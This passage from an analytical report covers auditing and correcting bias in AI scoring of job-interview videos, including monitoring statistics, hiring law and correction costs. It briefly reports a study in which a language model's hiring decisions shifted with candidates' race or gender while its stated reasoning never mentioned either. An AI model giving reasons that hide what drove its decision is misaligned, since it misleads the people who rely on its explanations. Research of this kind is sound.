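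Changes in coaching and equipment take effect more slowly. Advice to look into the lens spreads among candidates, a video platform may start to suppress background noise or correct users' gaze by default, and laptop makers move their cameras. None of this would appear in the vendor's list of software changes.

### A monitoring routine

Good logs come first, since nobody can work out a year later which version scored which candidate. For each interview, the employer needs to keep:

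- the versions of the speech recognition, language model and scoring model, and the wording of any prompt
- the questions, the date and the threshold
- the type of device, the quality of sound and picture, and the inputs the system used
- the transcript, the score and any scoring failure or retake
- the reviewer's decision, whether they watched the recording, and their reason if they departed from the score.

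Candidates' demographic details belong in a separate file that recruiters cannot open.

The most useful check is to re-score a fixed set of recordings before and after every update. If these scores change, the software has changed. If only the live scores change, the cause is more likely to be the applicants, the questions or the recording conditions. The recordings should come from paid volunteers who agree to long-term use, rather than from applicants, who may later ask for their recordings to be deleted. They should include the accents, ages, skin tones and disabilities that the employer expects among applicants, as well as bad light, cheap microphones and a few nonsense answers. The employer should withhold the set from the vendor, whose developers could otherwise tune the system to it.

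This test is sensitive because it compares each recording with itself. In an invented example, the changes in individual scores after an update have a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 recordings from each of two groups, the employer has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in average change of

2.8 × 0.3 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.12

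standard deviations, where 2.8 is the multiplier for 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Differences not much larger than this can do real harm. If 30 per cent of both groups passed before the update and one group's scores then fall by 0.2 standard deviations, its pass rate drops to about 23 per cent and the impact ratio to 0.78. Some models also give the same answer a different score each time, as Gaebler and colleagues found, so each recording needs several scores from each version.

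A fixed set cannot reveal new behaviour by applicants, so the employer should also have people rate a fresh sample of live interviews every year.

Live monitoring should cover everyone the employer invited, including those without a score. Suppose that women are 0.90 times as likely as men to complete the interview, 0.95 times as likely to get a usable score if they complete it, and 0.90 times as likely to pass if they get a score. Each stage looks acceptable, but invited women are only 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 times as likely as invited men to pass.

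Monitoring also needs to cover human overrides. If the software passes 30 per cent of both men and women, and recruiters then advance 20 per cent of the low-scoring men but only 5 per cent of the low-scoring women, 44 per cent of men and 33.5 per cent of women go through. The women's rate is 0.76 times the men's, and an audit of the software alone would miss this disparity.

It is easy to explain away a bad figure when there are vacancies to fill, so the employer should decide beforehand what will make it stop. The triggers below are examples, not legal standards:

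| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| After an update, one group's average on the fixed set moves by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the others | Keep the old version until the vendor has explained the change |
| One group has twice as many scoring failures as another | Have people review the unscored interviews and look for the cause |
| Impact ratio below 0.8, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Stop rejecting anyone on the basis of the score |
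| Impact ratio below 0.8, but chance could explain it | Review individual cases and collect more data |
| A nonsense answer passes | Stop using the score |

Frequent testing produces false alarms. Ten independent tests a month at the 5 per cent level have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one, even if the system treats every group alike. Monthly figures are therefore better used to prompt a closer look, with formal tests at longer, fixed intervals.

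When monitoring correctly flags a gap between groups, an American employer cannot respond by lowering the pass mark only for the group that did worse. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer has to change the assessment for everybody, for example by dropping a feature, rewriting a question or replacing the speech recognition.

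An appeal route catches errors that don't show up in averages. Candidates need to know that software scored their interview, and they need time to object before the job is filled. The reviewer should watch the recording without seeing the score and have the authority to reverse the decision. The employer should log reversals by group and by cause. A low number of appeals doesn't show that the system works well, because many candidates never learn why they failed.

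### The four-fifths rule and chance

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for sample size.

Suppose that 180 of 600 applicants in one group pass and 88 of 400 in another. The pass rates are 30 and 22 per cent, and the impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30 ≈ 0.73. To check whether chance could explain the gap, an analyst divides it by its standard error:

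z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the overall pass rate, 268 / 1,000. The result is 0.08 / 0.0286 ≈ 2.8. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Now suppose the second group has only 40 people and 9 of them pass. The impact ratio is 0.75, almost as bad as before, but z is only about 1.0, which is not significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.42 to 1.35, so the employer has too little data to tell whether the group faces a severe disadvantage, no disadvantage, or even an advantage.

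The number of people needed in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 22.5 per cent is

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.225 × 0.775) / 0.075² ≈ 540.

In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 50,000 people in each group, selection rates of 30 and 29 per cent give a z of about 3.5, although the ratio between them is 0.97. Employers should therefore consider both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it.

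### Applicants who are too few to count

Samples this large are hard to get for disabled applicants. When the comparison group is very large, the smaller group can be about half the usual size, but that is still roughly 250 people. If one applicant in a hundred stammers, the employer needs 25,000 applicants to reach 250, and 50,000 if only half of those who stammer disclose it. Pooling everyone with a disability would give a larger group, but stammering, blindness and autism affect different cues, and averaging over them could hide a large effect on any one group.

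Employers often have no record of which candidates are disabled. American law bans disability questions before a job offer, with an exception for certain voluntary surveys, but many candidates would not want to answer those surveys. A dashboard may therefore show no disability gap because it has no disability data.

Employers need other kinds of evidence here, such as tests with paid volunteers who have the relevant disabilities. They can also track how long each request for an adjustment took and what happened. Vendors can pool data across customers if the jobs and questions are similar. A single unusable transcript from a deaf candidate is reason enough to investigate, without waiting for a larger sample. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars selection criteria that tend to screen out an individual with a disability unless they are job-related and necessary to the business, so one person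 can have a case without group statistics.

### What job outcomes can and cannot show

Equal pass rates would not prove that a system picks the right people. To check that, the employer needs to know how candidates perform, but it has this information only for those it hired. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, had demographic data on every applicant to a company but interview outcomes only for those the company interviewed. When a new algorithm picked an applicant the company had passed over, there was no outcome to show whether the choice was good. In the extreme case, where a system rejects everyone who stammers, the employer has no performance records to show whether those rejections were mistakes.

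Selective labels don't always hurt the group that faced discrimination. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) models a biased manager who hires Black applicants only if they meet a higher standard than White applicants. The Black employees in the data are therefore unusually productive, and an algorithm trained on that data predicts higher productivity for Black applicants. This reversal depends on an accurate measure of productivity. An algorithm trained on the manager's decisions or opinions would learn the manager's prejudice.

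*Range restriction* makes a system look less valid than it is. Suppose scores correlate 0.30 with job performance among all applicants, but the employer hires only the top 30 per cent. The scores of the people hired have about half the spread of all applicants' scores, and their correlation with performance falls to about 0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80 per cent power takes about 85 people, while detecting one of 0.16 takes about 300. A small employer could easily conclude that a useful score is worthless. If an employer hires one group from a narrower range of scores than another, the score may also seem to predict performance less well for that group, even when the range is the only difference.

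Performance ratings have their own bias, since supervisors may favor expressive people, as interviewers do. Supervisors should rate staff without knowing their interview scores, and the employer should compare the ratings with measures such as repeat calls or errors in completed work. Those measures need checking too, because a manager who gives one group the worst shifts will lower its results.

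Comparing success rates among the people hired seems like a natural test of fairness, but equal rates can hide unequal treatment. In this invented example, each group has 200 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 stronger applicants | 90% would succeed | 75% would succeed |
| 100 weaker applicants | 60% would succeed | 60% would succeed |
| Hired | All 200 | Only the stronger 100 |
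| Success rate among those hired | 75% | 75% |

The employer hired Group A's weaker applicants but rejected Group B's weaker applicants, who were equally likely to succeed. The two groups' success rates match only because Group A's strong applicants were better and raised its average. A fairer comparison would look at applicants near the hiring threshold, where the employer's standard applies.

### Advancing some candidates at random

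The most direct remedy is to advance a few low scorers by lottery and see how they do. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates pass and the employer draws 35 of the other 700 (5 per cent) at random. Interviewers at the next stage should not know who came through the lottery. Each of the 35 represents 20 rejected candidates, so if 7 of them do well, an estimated 140 of the 700 (7 × 20) would have done well. This estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval of about 70 to 250, so the employer needs to combine several rounds before comparing groups.

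The lottery costs interview time and sometimes a worse hire. How much worse depends on the validity of the score. If hires come from the top 30 per cent, their average score is about 1.66 standard deviations higher than that of people below the threshold. With the correlation of 0.24 that Liff and colleagues found for HireVue's interviews, the expected difference in job performance is

0.24 × 1.66 ≈ 0.40

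standard deviations. If lottery candidates fill 5 of every 100 jobs, average performance among new staff falls by only 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.50 the loss would be about twice as large. The weaker the evidence for a score, the less it costs to check, so an employer with an unproven system has little excuse for not trying.

Employers should not rely on averages for jobs where one bad hire could injure somebody. For these jobs, the lottery should include only people who already hold the required qualifications, and those selected should get another interview instead of going straight into the job.

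Some candidates will object to losing a place to somebody with a lower score. That is reasonable when the scores are far apart, but small differences mean little. Scores from repeat interviews with HireVue's system correlated at 0.72, which implies a typical measurement error of √(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.53 standard deviations in each score. An employer could restrict the lottery to a band just below the threshold, where the loss is smallest, but it would then learn nothing about the lowest scorers, who may include people the system failed to understand.

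*Hiring as Exploration* proposes a more selective method. Its algorithm gives extra credit to candidates whose outcomes are harder to predict, because the employer has more to learn from hiring people unlike its current staff. In historical data from a large company, the candidates it picked had higher hiring rates than those chosen by the company's own screening, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A conventional algorithm also raised hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The study measured whether applicants received and accepted offers, not how they later performed, and the researchers had to estimate results for people the company never interviewed.

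### What New York City requires

Laws require much less than this routine. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the law applies to companies anywhere in the world that have candidates living in the city. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation.

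Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company Eticas.ai sells software for these audits, list demographic coverage and data reliability among the law's weaknesses in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

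For tools that give a score, the city's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023) argues that this can miss bias elsewhere in the distribution, and reports an example from real recruitment data. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 30 men and 10 women score high enough to get an interview. The official ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for interviews is 0.33. An employer should calculate the ratio at the cutoff it uses to select candidates.

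The rules call for historical data, which can come from other employers in some circumstances, so a published ratio may describe other companies' applicants and a version of the software that the vendor has since replaced. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by people who carry out such audits, treats checks on governance and risk management as prerequisites for a sound statistical analysis. The standard is sensible, though auditors who sell the extra checks stand to gain from it.

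### How many employers comply

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices from only 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion or using it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet the definition, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has concluded that it does not apply or does not use such a tool.

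In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The difference suggests that the department's reviews were superficial, though the 17 are also only potential violations.

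Applicants cannot complain about a score they do not know exists, so enforcement that depends on complaints can miss violations. In a statement reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local news blog, the Comptroller's office said that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, and that applicants were often unaware of it.

The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, and more money and staff, as described in WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes make inspections of hiring software more likely, but the department may not use its general enforcement powers on this law.

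### Illinois and California

Of these laws, only Illinois's was written specifically for video interviews. Since 2020, employers who use AI to analyse applicants' videos have had to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and which general characteristics it uses, and get their consent. Employers may share a video only with people whose expertise or technology is needed to evaluate the applicant, and must delete it within 30 days if the applicant asks.

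Under a 2022 amendment, an employer that relies solely on AI analysis of the videos to decide who gets an in-person interview must record the race and ethnicity of those who do and do not get one, and of those it hires, and send the figures to the state every year. Because the duty applies only to employers that rely solely on AI, one whose recruiters glance at each recording may have nothing to report, even if they follow the score every time. The reports also leave out sex, age and disability. A broader Illinois law, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to give notice that they use it.

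California's rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025, apply its existing employment discrimination law to automated systems, including those that analyze facial expression, word choice and voice in online interviews. Under the rules, judging applicants by tone of voice or facial expression may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability, and an employer may need to offer an accommodation. Employers must keep the system's data and related records for at least four years.

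The California rules give employers a reason to test for bias, though they do not require it. In a discrimination case, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A single test from before launch would carry less weight than regular monitoring, and an employer that found a gap and did nothing could end up worse off than it expected. From 1 January 2027, separate California privacy rules on automated decisions will require employers to notify applicants and either let them opt out or qualify for an exception, such as by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

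### The European duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act has the most complete set of monitoring duties, but they do not apply to high-risk recruitment systems until 2 December 2027. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work already applies.

The Act divides the duties between *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their name, and *deployers*, here the employers who use it. Providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for bias, build in automatic logging, document accuracy and collect evidence about performance after the sale. They must report serious incidents to the authorities. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell candidates that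 it is being used on them. An employer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

An employer may become a provider without intending to. If it sets up a general-purpose language model to score interviews, it has given the model a new high-risk purpose, and the provider's heavier duties can fall on the employer.

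The Act requires employers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a complaint about a rejected application, but too short for outcome analysis, since many new hires will not yet have had a performance review. But data protection law bars employers from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so they should decide before the first interview which data they need for outcome analysis, and separate names from scores where they can.

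Monitoring also needs data on ethnicity and disability, which European law protects strictly. According to Orrick, the July amendment broadened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. This may make it easier to compare groups, but employers will still need safeguards and candidates willing to share the data. The high-risk duties have not started yet, but the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions about them and have a person review them.

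### The federal position in the United States

American federal law distinguishes intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, once a plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

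The Justice Department now reads that law far more narrowly. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. In its view, liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam because White candidates had done better and then lost in the Supreme Court.

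The opinion would presume that selection procedures are job-related and let an employer defend one by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also rejects the Guidelines' rules for validation studies, which by its count include 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study of criterion validity alone. If a video interview system rewarded eye contact and disadvantaged one ethnic group, the Guidelines would require evidence that eye contact matters in the job, while the opinion might accept a plausible reason.

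The opinion's concern about pressure on employers is reasonable, and few small companies could meet 34 requirements. But Congress wrote "business necessity" into the statute in 1991 and put the burden of proof on the employer, and a test of mere rationality gives those words little effect. The opinion bases that test partly on a Supreme Court decision about housing. The opinion does not bind the courts, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that it binds only the EEOC. It does not address age discrimination law, and it accepts that statistics can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

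Federal agencies have begun to act on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review. In its agenda, the commission projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes such dates as aspirational. The rescission would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's guidance, but the commission says it would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

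Two further proposals concern data. In July, EEOC (2026) proposed ending the 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports cover employees, so they were never much use for checking how software treats applicants. The other proposal would matter more because it would end the duty to keep records of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, which are needed to calculate impact ratios.

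Title VII has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep collecting workforce data and retain their validation records, since the Guidelines also gave employers an accepted way to prove that a test was job-related. An employer that deletes its logs because a federal rule has lapsed may have to defend its video interviews in court without those records.

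## What it costs to correct bias in software and in conventional hiring

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argues that an unfair gap is easier to close when software made the decisions. His article *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) compares two of his own studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and a White-sounding name raised callbacks by 50 per cent. The work took months of faxing and waiting for employers to ring. In the second, he and other researchers studied a program that selects patients for extra medical care. The program used spending as a measure of sickness, and because society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones, it underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers found this by running patients' data through the program, and soon had a prototype of a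 corrected version.

The résumé study led to no such correction. It showed bias on average but did not identify which employers were at fault, and Mullainathan describes the effect of implicit bias training as "modest at best".

Mullainathan's argument assumes that a tester can measure bias by re-running inputs, that one change reaches every decision, and that the change lasts. It also depends on safeguards. He wanted stored data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors, and said that neither the rules nor the agency existed. In a 2018 paper, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that algorithms could be a force for equity "with the right safeguards". The published version, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), warns against treating "algorithmic" as a synonym for "objective", because people choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and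 the training data.

Mullainathan compares biased software to a camera that fails to register dark skin, which is easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. The comparison fits only part of a video interview system. Engineers can improve poor face tracking much as they would improve a camera. But if the model learned from human raters to reward eye contact, the bias began with people, and correcting it may mean paying for new ratings.

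### Finding bias in human decisions

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per company and sent four pairs of applications for each. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively White name. Employers contacted the Black-named applicants 2.1 percentage points less often, a gap equal to 9 per cent of the Black contact rate.

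The researchers also identified 23 companies that probably discriminated against Black applicants, with an expected false-positive rate of no more than 5 per cent. Identifying them took an enormous number of applications, but it weakens Mullainathan's point that such experiments cannot single out a firm. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

A single company would struggle to repeat the test. With 1,000 applications, half under each type of name, and a contact rate of 24 per cent, the standard error of the gap is about

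√(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 500) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 points, which is more than the average gap itself. If every application were independent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 points would take about 13,000 applications. Comparing applications to the same job reduces that number somewhat. Kline and colleagues do not give a cost per application, but at an invented $5 each, their 83,000 would have cost over $400,000.

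Testing software is far cheaper. Gao and colleagues put about 48,000 profiles through each model in their race test. At an illustrative 600 tokens per profile and $1 per million tokens, that costs $29 per model. The same number of video interviews would cost around $7,300 at that price, assuming each has five answers of 105 seconds and uses about 152,000 tokens at Gemini's default rate of one frame and 32 sound tokens per second. Making altered recordings in which only one thing has changed costs more than running them through the model, and testers may be unable to do it for a face or an accent, however much they spend.

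Résumé experiments also stop before the interview. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018) combined experiments that continued to the job offer in *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*. Across the 12 studies and more than 13,000 applications in the published version, majority applicants received 53 per cent more callbacks than comparable minority applicants and 145 per cent more job offers. Among applicants who got a callback, majority applicants were therefore about 60 per cent more likely to get an offer (2.45 / 1.53 = 1.60). *Racial discrimination in employment today* (2026) quotes Quillian, Lee and Oliver's conclusion that studies of callbacks alone "seriously underestimate" discrimination in hiring.

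The first premise is therefore strongest for interviews, the stage where human bias is hardest to study. To test live interviews, researchers have to train actors and send them to real employers, whereas software can score the same recording a thousand times. An employer can instead ask its interviewers to rate altered recordings. A thousand ratings at ten minutes each and $50 an hour would cost about $8,300, though interviewers who suspect a test may judge more carefully than usual.

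### What changes interviewers' decisions

Diversity training is the most familiar remedy. In a 2019 trial, Edward Chang, Katherine Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,000 employees of a global company to a short online course on bias or to a placebo course. The bias course improved attitudes among groups that had been less supportive of women, but didn't change their behaviour at work. It changed some behaviour among people who were already supportive. If such a course takes an hour and staff time costs $50 an hour, training 3,000 people costs $150,000 before any fee for the course.

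Hiding names on résumés costs almost nothing, but it can hurt minority candidates. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon studied a French programme in which the public employment service randomly sent employers résumés with or without names. Employers were less likely to interview minority candidates when the names were missing. The companies had volunteered, and may already have been treating minority candidates favourably. Recruiters who could see a minority candidate's name may also have made allowances for a gap in employment or a weaker school.

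The closest thing to a blind test for interviews comes from orchestra auditions. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse found that a screen between musician and jury raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 per cent, although their estimates were imprecise. A screen suits an audition because the jury only needs to hear the musician play. An employer that turns off the video in an interview similarly hides the candidate's face, but the interviewer can still hear the candidate's accent and tone.

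Structured interviews are the best-supported conventional remedy, because they also have the highest average validity of the methods compared earlier. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth found that Black applicants scored 0.32 standard deviations below White applicants in loosely structured interviews and 0.23 below in highly structured ones. If scores are normally distributed and half of the White applicants pass, the added structure raises the impact ratio from about 0.75 to 0.82. Part of each gap may reflect real differences in the answers. Structure may also do little to reduce the influence of nonverbal cues, a question on which the two meta-analyses described earlier disagreed. Writing questions and a scoring guide might take 60 hours per job, which would cost $3,000 at $50 an hour, and the employer can reuse them.

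Interviewer training is harder to assess, because better agreement between interviewers doesn't prove that they have become fairer. The recruiters' ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues had a reliability of 0.379 when a recruiter's general harshness counted as error and 0.575 when it didn't. The share of the variation that came from harshness or leniency was therefore about

1 − 0.379 / 0.575 ≈ 0.34.

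If an employer assigns candidates to recruiters at random, it could remove much of that third in a spreadsheet by subtracting each recruiter's average from the scores that recruiter gave. The personality raters in the same study agreed with one another much more than the recruiters did. They had nine hours of training, which comes to $450 per rater at $50 an hour, but they were also rating different qualities, so the training may not be the reason.

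Neither remedy removes a preference that all the raters share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 2,500 employers, each with 500 candidates. If interviewers' biases differ, some cancel out, so it helps to choose interviewers with different biases. It made little difference whether interviewers scored candidates as a panel or one after another.

Conventional hiring can partly match software's second advantage. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies where callbacks came from the same few telephone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting. This is only a correlation, and those companies may differ in other ways. But a company with one recruiting team has fewer people to train and one set of habits to change.

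### What changes a model's decisions

The cheapest software correction is to tell the model to disregard name and gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 résumés in Japanese format, 12 pairs of names and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a ten-point scale, the same résumé scored 0.16 points higher under a woman's name than under a man's. The instruction reduced the gap by about 0.02 points, which could be chance.

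Other prompts have done no better. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompt-based remedies, and neither worked. Most of the models it tested rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them, so an employer that checked only who advanced would have missed the bias in pay. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models, asking the models for reasons tended to make bias worse. When they scored candidates and drew up a shortlist, their average deviation from the fair result rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

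*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) helps to explain why earlier tests of anti-bias instructions looked promising. In a simple test, four such instructions cut gaps in interview rates to almost nothing. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

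Asking the models to reason before they answered removed those gaps, but they came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either. These models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently, but an employer should still test any correction with its full working prompt, including parts that seem unrelated to scoring, such as a paragraph about company culture.

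Removing the name worked much better for Hoffstedde and colleagues, eliminating nearly the whole gap. That was close to guaranteed, because the male and female versions of each résumé were identical without the name. Real candidates differ in other ways. In the Texas teaching applications described earlier, removing names and pronouns hardly changed the impact ratios, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* found bias arising from sociocultural markers in anonymised résumés. A recording reveals far more about a candidate than a list of hobbies does. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 per cent of those requests.

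Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. They ran texts that signalled different races and genders through it and averaged its internal state for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave them a direction, u, along which the model represents race or gender. As the model read each application, they moved its state v to a neutral point b on that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

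If one group averages 4 on this direction and the other averages 2, b is 3, and the edit moves every candidate to 3. In the realistic tests, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit worked even when a college affiliation was the only sign of race. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

This is the best evidence that a software correction can keep working with realistic prompts, but it covers only two racial groups, two genders and written applications. The correction may not work for a stammer or an averted gaze, where the model may have no single direction to edit. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could use it only on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

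Lowering the pass mark is simpler, but it also costs money. In the earlier example, where the group averages were 0.3 standard deviations apart, the impact ratio was 0.57 when 10 per cent of the higher-scoring group passed and 0.76 when half did. Lowering the pass mark from the first level to the second would send another 400 of every 1,000 applicants in that group to the next stage. At $25 for half an hour of an interviewer's time, interviewing them would cost $10,000, and the ratio would still be below 0.8.

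### How long a correction lasts

Software's training doesn't fade, but the vendor may replace the software. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit's results stay valid, using decisions about funding start-ups instead of hiring. In September 2025, Facchini gave four language models the same pitch with different founders' names and universities, and had them decide whether to invest and how much. A year later, providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit.

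Only GPT-4.1 was still running under the same dated name, and its pattern of bias had changed. In 2025 it gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than those with White American names, but this advantage had disappeared by 2026. A joint test of nine effects found a significant change overall (p = 0.005), although no single effect was significant under the strictest test. The 2025 records also lack the provider's confirmation of which model produced the responses.

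A correction designed for one model can miss the same bias in its successor. Every model favoured founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave them more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often, with the gap in funding rates rising from 7 to 33 percentage points. An employer that had corrected only the hiring equivalent of funding amounts would have missed the new model's main bias.

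Providers gave between zero and six months' notice. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had promised six months and gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. A vendor can protect itself by running an open-weight model on its own machines, which would also allow the internal edit that Karvonen and Marks tested. But it would have to pay for the hardware, and its model might fall behind the best commercial ones.

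The effects of training interviewers also fade, because some interviewers leave and others return to old habits. If a third of interviewers leave each year, the company has to pay about a third of the original training cost again each year to train their replacements. Bias can persist despite this turnover, since Kline and colleagues found that companies' racial gaps lasted over time.

### What an audit buys

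Audit prices are hard to compare because most firms don't publish them. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026), written for the auditor Bias Audit USA, lists that firm's prices as $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. Large firms commonly charge five figures for complex work. SOMA advertises a New York compliance audit for $9,000, including the public posting. According to Langley, employers must repeat the audit every year and after any significant change to the tool.

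These sellers have an interest in making audits sound necessary, but a published price is better evidence of what an audit costs than a guess. The price covers finding the gaps covered by New York's law, but not correcting them. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips points out that a vendor may commission the audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit has been done.

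### A worked comparison

The cost of a correction depends heavily on how many people it helps. For one year,

cost per unfair rejection avoided = (detection + correction + yearly monitoring) / (decisions per year × reduction in the unfair rejection rate).

A rejection is unfair here if the candidate would have passed had the assessment ignored something irrelevant to the job. Suppose that 1 applicant in 100 is unfairly rejected, whether software or people do the scoring. Assume also that retraining the model or dropping the faulty cue prevents all of these rejections, while structured interviews with trained interviewers prevent half. Both assumptions about prevention favour software.

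Among the figures below, only the audit fees, $1,950 for the small employer and $9,000 for the large one, come from published prices. The rest are illustrative:

- **Retraining** costs $33,000 for either employer. Two people rate each of 4,500 answers at four minutes a time, which takes 600 hours and costs $30,000. Legal advice costs $3,000.
- **Structured interviews** cost $3,000 for each type of job, with one type at the small employer and 20 at the large one. The employers train 4 and 400 interviewers for nine hours each, then have a second person rate a tenth of the interviews.

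| Employer and correction | Detection | Correction | Monitoring | Unfair rejections avoided | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 applicants, retrain the model | $5,000 | $33,000 | $5,000 | 2 | $21,500 |
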